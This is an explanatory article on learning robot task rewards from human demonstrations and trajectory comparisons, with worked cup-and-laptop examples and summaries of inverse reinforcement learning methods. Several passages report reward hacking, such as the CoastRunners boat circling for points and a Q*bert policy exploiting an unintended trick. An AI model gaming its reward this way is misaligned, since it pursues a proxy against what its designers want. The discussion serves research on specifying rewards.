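# Learning a task reward from demonstrations and trajectory comparisons, and planning with it

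## Specifying a task by showing and comparing

Reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning for giving a machine a task that nobody can write down as a formula. A person demonstrates the task, or watches two of the machine's attempts and picks the better one. A program uses this feedback to infer a *reward function*, a rule that scores each situation by how good it is for the task. A second program then looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. In robotics, the feedback is about movements, such as how an arm reaches across a desk or how a car merges into traffic.

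### Agents, rewards and plans

An *agent* is the part of a system that chooses what to do, such as the control program of a robot arm. At any moment the arm and its surroundings are in some *state*, which consists of the angles of the joints and the position of each object on the desk. The agent picks an *action*, such as a small turn of each motor, which leads to the next state. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

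The reward function scores each state (or each state together with the action taken there), and the sum of these scores along a trajectory is its *return*. In much of the robotics work the reward has a very plain form. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, start from *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as its clearance from an obstacle, and compute the return as a weighted sum of them:

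R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ stands for a trajectory, Φ(ξ) for the list of its feature values and w for the list of weights. The designer supplies the features, so the program only has to learn the weights. This keeps the problem small, which helps when a person has to spend time providing each piece of data. However, a property missing from the list of features cannot affect the reward. For example, if no feature measures how far a cup tilts, the reward cannot penalize tilting the cup and spilling the coffee.

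Two kinds of program turn a reward function into behaviour. A *planner* starts from the current state, uses a dynamics model to predict where various sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence with the highest predicted return. A *policy* maps each state directly to an action. Training shapes the policy beforehand, over many attempts, and the agent does not search when it acts. A better planner or a longer training run finds trajectories with a higher return, even if the return doesn't measure what the designer wanted.

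### What goes wrong with a hand-written reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for completing the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent drove in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, timing each pass to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

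The learning algorithm had worked correctly. The score was a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for what the designers wanted, and it stopped matching their goal in a part of the game where someone trying to win the race has no reason to linger. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) calls this pattern reward hacking, and defines it as what happens when an agent pursues a proxy that suits one range of behaviour and, outside that range, does worse at the true objective. The paper's remedy is to keep the agent close to a reference behaviour while it pursues the proxy.

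The boat is only one example, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves a more general result. It calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return on one while lowering it on the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may pick actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions that don't rank every policy identically are unhackable only if one of them is constant. So for practically any proxy, some change of policy improves the proxy and harms the real objective. Training won't necessarily find that change, and the paper also proves that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies.

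For many physical tasks, it is hard to write even a plausible proxy for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't obvious which function of a camera image would measure whether a table is clean. Driving is hard to specify for a different reason. Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a driver wants several things at once and can hardly state exactly how much each matters relative to the others.

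OpenAI's suggested fixes for the boat's behavior included demonstrations and human feedback. Most people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. A very small amount of human evaluation might have been enough to stop the circling.

### From demonstration to correction

A person first demonstrates the task a few times, guiding the robot's arm by hand or steering it with a controller. A program uses these demonstrations to form a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It then shows the person two trajectories at a time and records which one they prefer. Each answer is a *comparison*. The program fits a *reward model* to all the feedback so far. This model is the learned reward, as opposed to the one the person has in mind. A planner then searches for a trajectory with a high return under the reward model, or a training algorithm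 trains a policy to achieve a high return. The person watches what the robot does and gives more feedback where it is wrong, and the program fits the reward model again.

Watching and correcting are necessary because a learned reward is also a proxy, so the theorem about proxies applies to it. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes ended up with bizarre behaviour that scored well only according to the reward model.

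A demonstration is rich in information because it records what the person did at every time step, whereas Bıyık (2022) observes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a comparison records only a judgment about whole trajectories. But the person's skill at the controls limits what a demonstration can convey. Stanford AI Lab describes a task in which users steered a robot arm with a joystick past an obstacle to a black pad. Even a user with extensive experience of controlling robots moved the arm very choppily and did not get it all the way to the goal. The arm has many more joints than a joystick has directions, so the equipment itself causes some of the clumsiness. A program that assumes such a recording shows exactly what the user wanted will infer a preference for jerky movement and for stopping short of the goal.

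Even with better controllers, people's demonstrations may not match what they want from a machine. Bıyık and colleagues cite 2017 work by Basu and others suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive in their own demonstrations.

Comparing behaviours requires much less of a person than demonstrating the task. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) require only that the expert can tell which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal, not that she knows how to reach it. The robot can perform both behaviours because it produced them itself, whereas it may be unable to reproduce a movement that a human demonstrates.

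The drawback of comparisons is that each choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. Ten answers can therefore single out one reward function from at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely candidates, and only if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and every answer is reliable. Neither condition holds in practice. Stanford AI Lab judges comparisons to be more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. They are less accurate, however, when neither trajectory looks anything like the wanted behaviour, because people then find it very hard to choose consistently.

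### Origins

Work on demonstrations goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward. Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. A constant reward, for example, fits any behaviour. They proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones. Abbeel and Ng (2004) then treated the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features, the form that Bıyık and colleagues still use.

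Learning from comparisons has a separate origin in swarm robotics, where many small robots act together. An expert can hardly imagine herself as one robot in a swarm, and often does not know what that robot should do. Akrour and colleagues therefore designed a loop in which the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to generate the next candidate. They wanted a competent policy after a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) argued in a second paper, *APRIL*, that an expert who can neither design a reward nor demonstrate the target behaviour can often still rank what the robot does.

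Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach in 2017 and scaled it up. They replaced the weighted hand-coded features with a deep neural network and had people judge video clips of one to two seconds instead of the whole trajectories that Akrour's experts had judged. They estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work for less than ten times the human effort.

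### A cup and a laptop

A small invented example makes the quantities concrete. A robot arm carries a full cup across a desk on which a laptop stands. The only choice is the width *a* of the detour around the laptop, from 0 (straight past it) to 1 (the widest arc the desk allows). Two features describe each path:

progress = 1 − 0.8a²

clearance = 0.2 + 1.2a − 0.4a²

The first half of the detour, from a = 0 to a = 0.5, reduces progress by 0.2 and increases clearance by 0.5, while going on to a = 1 reduces progress by another 0.6 and increases clearance by only 0.3 more.

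Suppose the designer has narrowed the person's taste to three candidate weightings of progress and clearance, in that order: *hurried* (1, 0), *balanced* (0.8, 0.6) and *careful* (0.6, 0.8). The person will judge three example paths. The last three columns give each path's return under each weighting.

| Path | a | Progress | Clearance | Hurried | Balanced | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
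| Direct | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Wide | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The person's real weighting is careful, but the program does not have this information. Under this weighting, the return is 0.76 + 0.96a − 0.8a², which peaks at 1.048 when a = 0.6. A planner with the right weights would choose that width, slightly outside the middle path.

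A designer might write something like the hurried weighting in a first attempt, since the obvious purpose of the task is to get the cup across the desk. A planner that maximises it sends the cup straight past the laptop, a result worth 0.76 by the person's own standard. The balanced weighting is also wrong, but its best width is about 0.41, which the person would value at 1.019. Mistaking the careful weighting for the hurried one loses about ten times as much value here as mistaking it for the balanced one, which loses very little.

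### Noisily rational choice

To infer weights from what people do, a program needs an assumption about how their behaviour depends on the reward they have in mind. If people always chose the best option, one slip would rule out the true reward for good. The usual assumption is softer. Under *noisily rational choice*, a person picks better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the scaled return:

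P(ξ chosen from a set of options) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option ξ′ in the set. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably choices follow the return. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Christiano and colleagues trace the rule to the psychologists Luce and Shepard.

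For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced. A comparison has only two options. This special case is called the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of choosing either trajectory depends only on the difference between their returns. Bıyık and colleagues use a separate coefficient for demonstrations, which makes sense because someone who demonstrates a task poorly may still be good at comparing trajectories.

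Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine β and the size of the weights separately. Bıyık and colleagues therefore cap the length of the weight vector at 1. The three cup weightings all have length 1 (for instance, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so they differ only in the balance between progress and clearance.

To a careful person, the wide path is better than the direct one by 0.92 − 0.76 = 0.16. With β = 5, they pick it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69 percent, so nearly a third of the time they choose the path their own reward ranks lower. A balanced person would pick the wide path about 31 percent of the time and a hurried one less than 2 percent. The answer "wide" is therefore about 38 times as likely from a careful person as from a hurried one, but only 2.2 times as likely as from a balanced one. A single comparison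 can nearly rule out the hurried weighting while leaving the other two plausible.

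## Collecting demonstrations and inferring a first reward

### Recording a movement

Bıyık and colleagues name three ways to record a demonstration on a robot: guiding the arm by hand (*kinesthetic teaching*), steering it with a controller (*teleoperation*), and acting in a virtual reality simulation. Each method adds its own errors.

When a person guides the arm by hand, the recording contains only positions that the arm can reach. However, because the person supplies the force, the recording doesn't show which motor commands would move the arm along the same path. This matters more for copying actions than for learning a reward over states. The person also has to stand next to the arm and move several of its joints at once, and where the path runs close to their body, their stance may affect the movement as much as their preferences do.

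Teleoperation records the commands, but the controller, such as a joystick, may distort them. Even familiar controls can do this. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In pilot runs the steering was too sensitive and the brake not sensitive enough, and some participants later recognised their own driving by the jitter. The researchers had to adjust the controls and smooth the recordings.

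Virtual reality can let a person move a gripper much as they would move their own hand, without being limited to the few directions a joystick can control. But the person usually can't feel weight, contact or motion. The driving simulator also lacked motion, which Basu and colleagues warn may have dulled people's sense of speed. Someone who can't feel a car accelerate may demonstrate a speed that they would dislike on the road.

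### Matching features

Suppose the recordings are good. The program now needs weights w that explain them. Abbeel and Ng looked for behaviour whose average features equal the demonstrator's. With m demonstrations, that average is

Φ̃ = (1/m) Σ Φ(ξᵢ)

and a distribution P over trajectories matches it if

Σ P(ξ) Φ(ξ) = Φ̃

Because the return is a weighted sum of features, a demonstrator and an imitator with the same expected features Φ̃ have the same expected return, w · Φ̃, for any weights w. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the imitator therefore matches the demonstrator's expected return under the true reward, even though that reward is unknown.

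But many behaviours match the same features. A robot that takes the cup along the middle path 80 percent of the time, and along the direct and wide paths 10 percent each, has average features (0.76, 0.68). So does a robot that alternates evenly between detours of width 0.28 and 0.72 and never takes the middle path.

The reward ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified also remains. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In the cup example, part of this set is easy to work out, since the middle path is the best of the three whenever the weight on clearance is between 0.4 and 2 times the weight on progress. This ratio is 0.75 for the balanced weighting and 1.33 for the careful one, so a single demonstration of the middle path is consistent with both.

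### The maximum-entropy solution

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the distribution with the highest *entropy* among those that match the features. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some paths without support from the demonstrations.

To find this distribution, maximise −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ) subject to two conditions: the features match and the probabilities add up to 1. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, here a list of numbers w for the features and a number λ for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero gives

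−log P(ξ) − 1 + w · Φ(ξ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ξ) = exp(w · Φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · Φ(ξ′))

The *normaliser* Z(w) sums over every possible trajectory ξ′. This is the noisily rational choice model again, with β absorbed into the size of the weights. The reward weights are the multipliers of the matching condition, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives this as the reason the reward is linear in the features.

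The program still has to find w. Ziebart and colleagues choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is w · Φ̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

Φ̃ − Σ P(ξ) Φ(ξ)

The gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood is the difference between the demonstrated features and the features that the current weights predict. If the demonstrations show more clearance than predicted, the weight on clearance goes up. When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, so following the gradient leads to weights whose predicted features match the demonstrated ones. When outcomes are random, the 2008 method assumes, as an approximation, that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

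The distribution covers whole paths, which changes the probabilities when routes overlap. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road and fork later. A model that chooses one turn at a time gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In a turn-by-turn model, the best route may not be the most probable, so a program that fits such a model may infer an ordinary preference incorrectly.

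### Why the normaliser is expensive

Z(w) changes with w, so the program must recompute it at each step of the fit. With ten actions available at each of 20 time steps, Z(w) is a sum over 10²⁰ action sequences.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path, because all paths through a given state share the same possible continuations. A backward pass computes the total exponentiated reward of all possible continuations from each state, which gives a probability for each action. A forward pass then computes how often the agent would visit each state, which is all the gradient requires.

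They applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. To save computation time, they summed only over a fixed class of reasonably good routes. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3 percent for the turn-by-turn model and 72.4 percent for the fastest route. The gain over the turn-by-turn model is small but statistically significant.

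A road network has a finite number of segments and a known map, but a robot arm has continuous joint angles, so the sum in Z(w) becomes an integral, as in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), and usually can't be computed exactly. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy approach. The usual workaround is to estimate Z(w) from a sample of trajectories generated by another policy. If the sample misses trajectories with a high return under w, the estimate is too low and the demonstration looks more probable under w than it is.

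### A belief over rewards

Fitting a single w to a single demonstration can go badly wrong. Only a robot that always takes the middle path matches that path's features exactly, so the fitting procedure keeps enlarging the weights without limit, as if the person never made a mistake. The alternative is to keep a belief over all the candidate weightings and update it with Bayes' rule:

b(w) ∝ P(demonstration | w) × prior(w)

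*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this version. The prior can express what a designer already knows, for example that most states have a reward near zero or that a few goal states have a high one. The method models each action separately, with a probability that grows with the exponential of the return the expert would get by taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Normalising this probability requires a sum over only the actions available in one state, but evaluating each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem. A random walk through the space of rewards keeps the computation manageable, because neighbouring rewards usually have similar optimal policies. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, the method recovered rewards and policies with smaller errors than Ng and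 Russell's algorithm.

The belief needs a constant that makes it add up to 1 over all rewards. The random walk compares only ratios between rewards, so this constant cancels and nobody has to compute it. The normaliser inside P(demonstration | w) is a different matter. It takes a different value for each reward, so it doesn't cancel. Yet Ramachandran and Amir fold both into one constant when they write down the belief. Bıyık and colleagues do something similar for whole trajectories in DemPref, their algorithm for combining demonstrations with comparisons:

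b(w) ∝ exp(β w · Σ Φ(ξᵢ)) × prior(w)

The sum here runs over the demonstrations alone, and Z(w) has disappeared.

### The cup demonstration

The person with the laptop now demonstrates the middle path. The program starts by giving the three weightings equal probability and assumes a rationality coefficient of 2, because people tend to be clumsy with robot arms. The table shows the calculation with and without the normaliser, which here covers only the three named paths.

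| Weighting | exp(2 × return of middle path) | Sum over three paths | Probability of middle path | Belief without normaliser | Belief with normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 4.95 | 13.83 | 0.358 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Balanced | 8.33 | 19.20 | 0.434 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Careful | 8.00 | 18.87 | 0.424 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Leaving out Z(w) has the same effect as multiplying the prior by Z(w). A weighting then scores higher if it gives high returns to paths in general, including those the person didn't take. The hurried weighting gives the wide path only 0.20, so its Z(w) is the smallest, and leaving Z(w) out underrates it.

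The error favours the true weighting here only by luck. Suppose the designer measures progress from a different zero, which adds 1 to the progress of every path. All the paths gain equally, so the choice probabilities and the belief computed with the normaliser stay the same. The shortcut, however, now gives 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The change of zero alone has lowered belief in the careful weighting from 0.38 to 0.25.

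The belief also depends on the set of alternatives. If the normaliser covers every width from 0 to 1 instead of three paths, the belief becomes 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34. A designer who normalises over a handful of sampled trajectories is therefore assuming something about what the person could have done. Normalising over a sample is still better than not normalising, because the result no longer depends on where each feature has its zero.

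The program learns very little from one demonstration here, however it does the sum. With the three-path normaliser, ten identical demonstrations would bring its belief to about 0.08, 0.51 and 0.41. That would nearly rule out the hurried weighting but slightly favour the wrong one of the other two.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent acting on such a belief minimises its expected loss by maximising the return under the mean reward. After one demonstration, the mean weights are about (0.79, 0.49) and the best width is 0.36. The careful person values the resulting path at 1.00 and the path they demonstrated at 1.04, so at this stage the robot would do better to copy the demonstration.

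### When people don't demonstrate what they want

Noisily rational choice treats a bad demonstration as random scatter around a good one. Scatter averages out over many demonstrations, but a habit doesn't.

Basu and colleagues asked 15 people to drive a simulated route. In a later session, they rode as passengers in the simulator and rated four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own, though they weren't told it was theirs. They preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). The difference was significant on only two of the four test tasks, so the size of any correction seems to depend on the situation.

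The participants did not notice the mismatch. On each task, at least 80 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 percent had misidentified their own style. Asking people whether they want a car to drive as they do would therefore not reveal the problem. The sample was a small group of students, most of them under 25. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that in a later study by the university's Craig and Nojoumian, people who trusted self-driving cars did want a car that matched their own driving. A designer could not apply a single correction to everyone's demonstrations.

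Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Bıyık and colleagues cite 2020 work by Kwon and others, who found that people in risky situations act consistently cautiously or consistently daringly, depending on what they stand to gain or lose, even when this is not the best choice. If the person with the cup always swings too wide because they are nervous, the program will infer that they prefer more clearance.

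### Rewards that beat the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning normally looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so the result depends on the demonstrator's skill. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. T-REX takes short segments from pairs of ranked demonstrations and trains a neural network to assign a higher return to the segment from the better demonstration. If the trend along the ranking continues past the best demonstration, a policy trained on this reward can outperform every demonstration.

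Ranking also avoids the computationally demanding sum over all trajectories. Each training example is a Bradley–Terry comparison with only two terms in the denominator, so the program doesn't need a dynamics model. It doesn't need the demonstrator's actions either, so recordings of states alone would be enough.

The main tests used demonstrations from partly trained game-playing and walking programs, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari video games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. On simulated walking robots, it beat the demonstrations for two body types, but in one test with a third, the four-legged Ant, it did worse than the best demonstration. When Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice human players, with true rankings, T-REX clearly beat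 the best demonstration in three of five games.

A policy can score highly even when its learned reward is wrong. In Q*bert the policy scored more than 32,000 points against a best demonstration of 800, but the learned reward matched the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones.

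The rankings do not have to be perfect. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 percent of the pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from video, 63 to 88 percent of the resulting pairs were correct, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Ranking a learning program's attempts by time, with later ones counted as better, also gave useful rewards.

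*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which produces the ranking without a person. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of noise to that policy's actions. More noise should make the behaviour worse, so D-REX ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noise and uses T-REX to learn a reward from that ranking.

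This works only if noise harms what the person cares about more than it harms anything else. In the cup example, random variation around the middle path lowers the average return under all three weightings by almost the same amount, so the automatic ranking would hardly distinguish them. But a careful person ranking the three paths would put the wide path above the direct one, and a balanced person would do the opposite.

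*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method for demonstrators of mixed skill, objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX learn a reward once and then train a policy on it. The policy may reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward is untested. The failure in Hero is consistent with this problem, although Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute it to poor extrapolation and the game's greater complexity.

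### Asking a language model what matters

A person can also say what a demonstration was meant to show. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses short, spoken-style instructions to narrow down the rewards that fit a demonstration. The method comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and VietNamNet lists it for the 2026 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation. In a task that closely resembles the cup example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene, and a reward network trained on few demonstrations can easily rely on numbers irrelevant to the task.

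If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same endpoints and infers what the person was avoiding. GPT-4o then marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant to the clarified instruction. These marks form the *mask*. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward network's output. The total loss is the maximum-entropy loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

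Deleting the irrelevant numbers, though easier, would let a single wrong mark permanently hide something important. In simulation, deletion did poorly with the language model's masks, while the penalty worked despite their errors. A network given the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to predict equally well which of two trajectories the simulated person preferred.

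With vague instructions, the mask erred mostly by marking irrelevant numbers. It caught 91 percent of the relevant numbers, but only 53 percent of the numbers it marked were relevant. Clarification produced a correct instruction 76 percent of the time. It raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant to 71 percent, but the share of relevant numbers caught fell slightly, to 88 percent. The test covered only six simple preferences. Hwang and colleagues also trained the reward network using clarified instructions from the most accurate of five rounds, which probably inflates the later results.

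They also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 1,200 hand-guided demonstrations covering 50 preferences. They used the learned reward to pick the best trajectory from a test set. The gap between its pick and the true best was 45 percent smaller than for the network without masks, and 59 percent smaller when the masks were perfect. Two experts gave all the demonstrations, following preferences the researchers assigned, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles ordinary users or habits like those of the drivers.

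A mask can specify which properties count, but not how much each counts. In the simulations, every property had a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, so no two simulated people cared about the same things to different degrees. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" would rule out the hurried weighting, which ignores clearance, but would leave the balanced and careful weightings as hard to tell apart as before.

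## Fitting a reward to comparisons

A demonstration of the middle path does little to distinguish the balanced weighting from the careful one. A choice between the direct path and the wide one distinguishes them better, because the two weightings rank those paths in opposite orders.

### From two clips to a loss

The program cuts recorded trajectories into segments and shows a person two of them as short clips. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the person could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program stored the two segments with a number μ, which was 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. It discarded the pair if the person answered "can't tell".

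The program then adjusts the reward model until it predicts the stored answers well. For each pair, it adds up the predicted rewards along the two segments to get the returns R₁ and R₂. If β is 1, noisily rational choice gives the first clip the probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives the Bradley–Terry model in its usual form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

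If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. The best-fitting reward makes this product as large as possible, which is the same as making its negative logarithm as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

This is the *cross-entropy loss*. Minimising it amounts to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the difference in return as the input (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

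Suppose the model predicts a return of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If they choose the second, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313. The derivative of the loss is P − μ with respect to R₁ and μ − P with respect to R₂. Gradient descent moves each return opposite to its derivative. The last column of the table shows the returns after a step of size 0.5.

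| Answer | μ | Loss | Derivative for R₁ | Derivative for R₂ | New returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clip | 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | +0.269 | 2.13 and 0.87 |
| Second clip | 0 | 1.313 | +0.731 | −0.731 | 1.63 and 1.37 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.813 | +0.231 | −0.231 | 1.88 and 1.12 |

An answer that agrees with the model slightly widens the gap between the two trajectories' predicted returns, while one that contradicts the model narrows it with an update almost three times as large. A tie also narrows the gap, so it carries information too.

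The program can change the returns only by changing the weights or network parameters that produce them. For a weighted sum of features, the weights change in proportion to β(μ − P) times the difference between the two lists of features. Suppose the program starts from the balanced weighting (0.8, 0.6) with β = 5, and the person prefers the wide path to the direct one. The wide path has 0.8 less progress and 0.8 more clearance, so the model gave that answer a probability of 0.31. A step of size 0.05 changes the weights to about (0.66, 0.74), most of the way to the careful weighting (0.6, 0.8).

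Because the return is a plain sum of the rewards a neural network predicts for each time step, training on a comparison pushes the predicted reward at every step of a clip equally. If the arm moves well for a second and then spills the coffee, and the person prefers another clip, training lowers the predicted reward for the good movement as well as for the spill. Only other comparisons, in which the good movement appears without a spill, can correct this.

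### Features, states or histories

A weighted sum of features has few unknowns, so a few dozen answers can be enough to estimate the weights usefully, and the program can keep a full probability distribution over them. A neural network can represent properties that nobody listed as features. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in their robot tasks were all quadratic functions of known features, so a simpler model would have been enough. They used a network because they also wanted to train behaviours whose reward had no known formula. For the robot tasks, the network had two layers of 64 units and took the current observation and action as input. For the Atari games, it took the last four frames of the screen.

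Neither of these can express a preference about the order of events. If the robot should wipe the desk before it puts the cup down, a reward for single states works only if the state records whether the desk has been wiped. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) adds a psychological reason for using the history. People watch a clip from start to finish, so earlier events can affect how they judge later ones, and a striking moment can count for more than the rest.

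In Kim and colleagues' model, the reward at each step depends on everything in the segment up to that step. A second part of the network uses the whole segment to compute an importance weight for each step, and the return is the weighted sum of the rewards. If every weight is 1 and the reward depends only on the current state and action, this reduces to the ordinary model. They trained three kinds of reward model on the same human answers and then trained policies on fixed datasets. The table shows average scores over eight runs, which for the arm tasks are success rates in percent.

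| Tasks | True reward | Single-state network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Arm manipulation | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Access to the history can't fully explain the transformer's lead, because the recurrent network, an older sequence model, also reads the history and did worse than the single-state network on the arm tasks. Most of the transformer's lead in hopping and walking comes from one dataset, on which the single-state network averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3. The maze results are stronger evidence, since the transformer beat the single-state network on all four mazes. A reward that depends on history also makes planning harder, because the value of a state depends on how the robot reached it.

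A designer who already has a rough reward can keep it and use comparisons to learn only a correction. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds this learned correction to the hand-written reward. For the cup, the hand-written reward might be the hurried weighting, and the comparisons would then have to supply the missing value of clearance.

### How much to show at once

Christiano and colleagues found that comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips in their robot tasks. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips above that length, which for the robots were 1.5 seconds long, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task.

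*SP3O* (2026) derives a similar trade-off mathematically for a method that trains a policy from segment comparisons without a reward model. If a person can watch N time steps in total, segments of length L give N/(2L) comparisons. With short segments, the person has to guess how well things will go after the final state. Longer segments reduce the effect of that guess, but there are fewer of them and their returns vary more. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested segments of 1 to 20 steps with simulated answers. Longer segments clearly helped in some experiments but made no visible difference in others.

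Some recent work has people compare whole attempts instead of segments. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that two segments of a long task may come from different stages, which makes them hard to compare. But a label for a whole attempt gives little information about any single step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how this affects the amount of data needed to train a policy on a fixed dataset. When each trajectory is labeled with one noisy number for its return, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows, in the worst case, with the fourth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the requirement by 16. For pairwise preferences, they prove an upper bound that grows at the same rate.

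### Overfitting and slips

Once a reward model ranks every stored pair correctly, fitting it without a penalty would keep inflating its rewards indefinitely, as happens with a single demonstration. The usual way to prevent this is *regularisation*, which penalises large network parameters. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37 percent of the answers and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on them between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest that the network was memorising individual answers, and a ratio near 1 would suggest that the penalty was too strong for the network to learn much from the answers.

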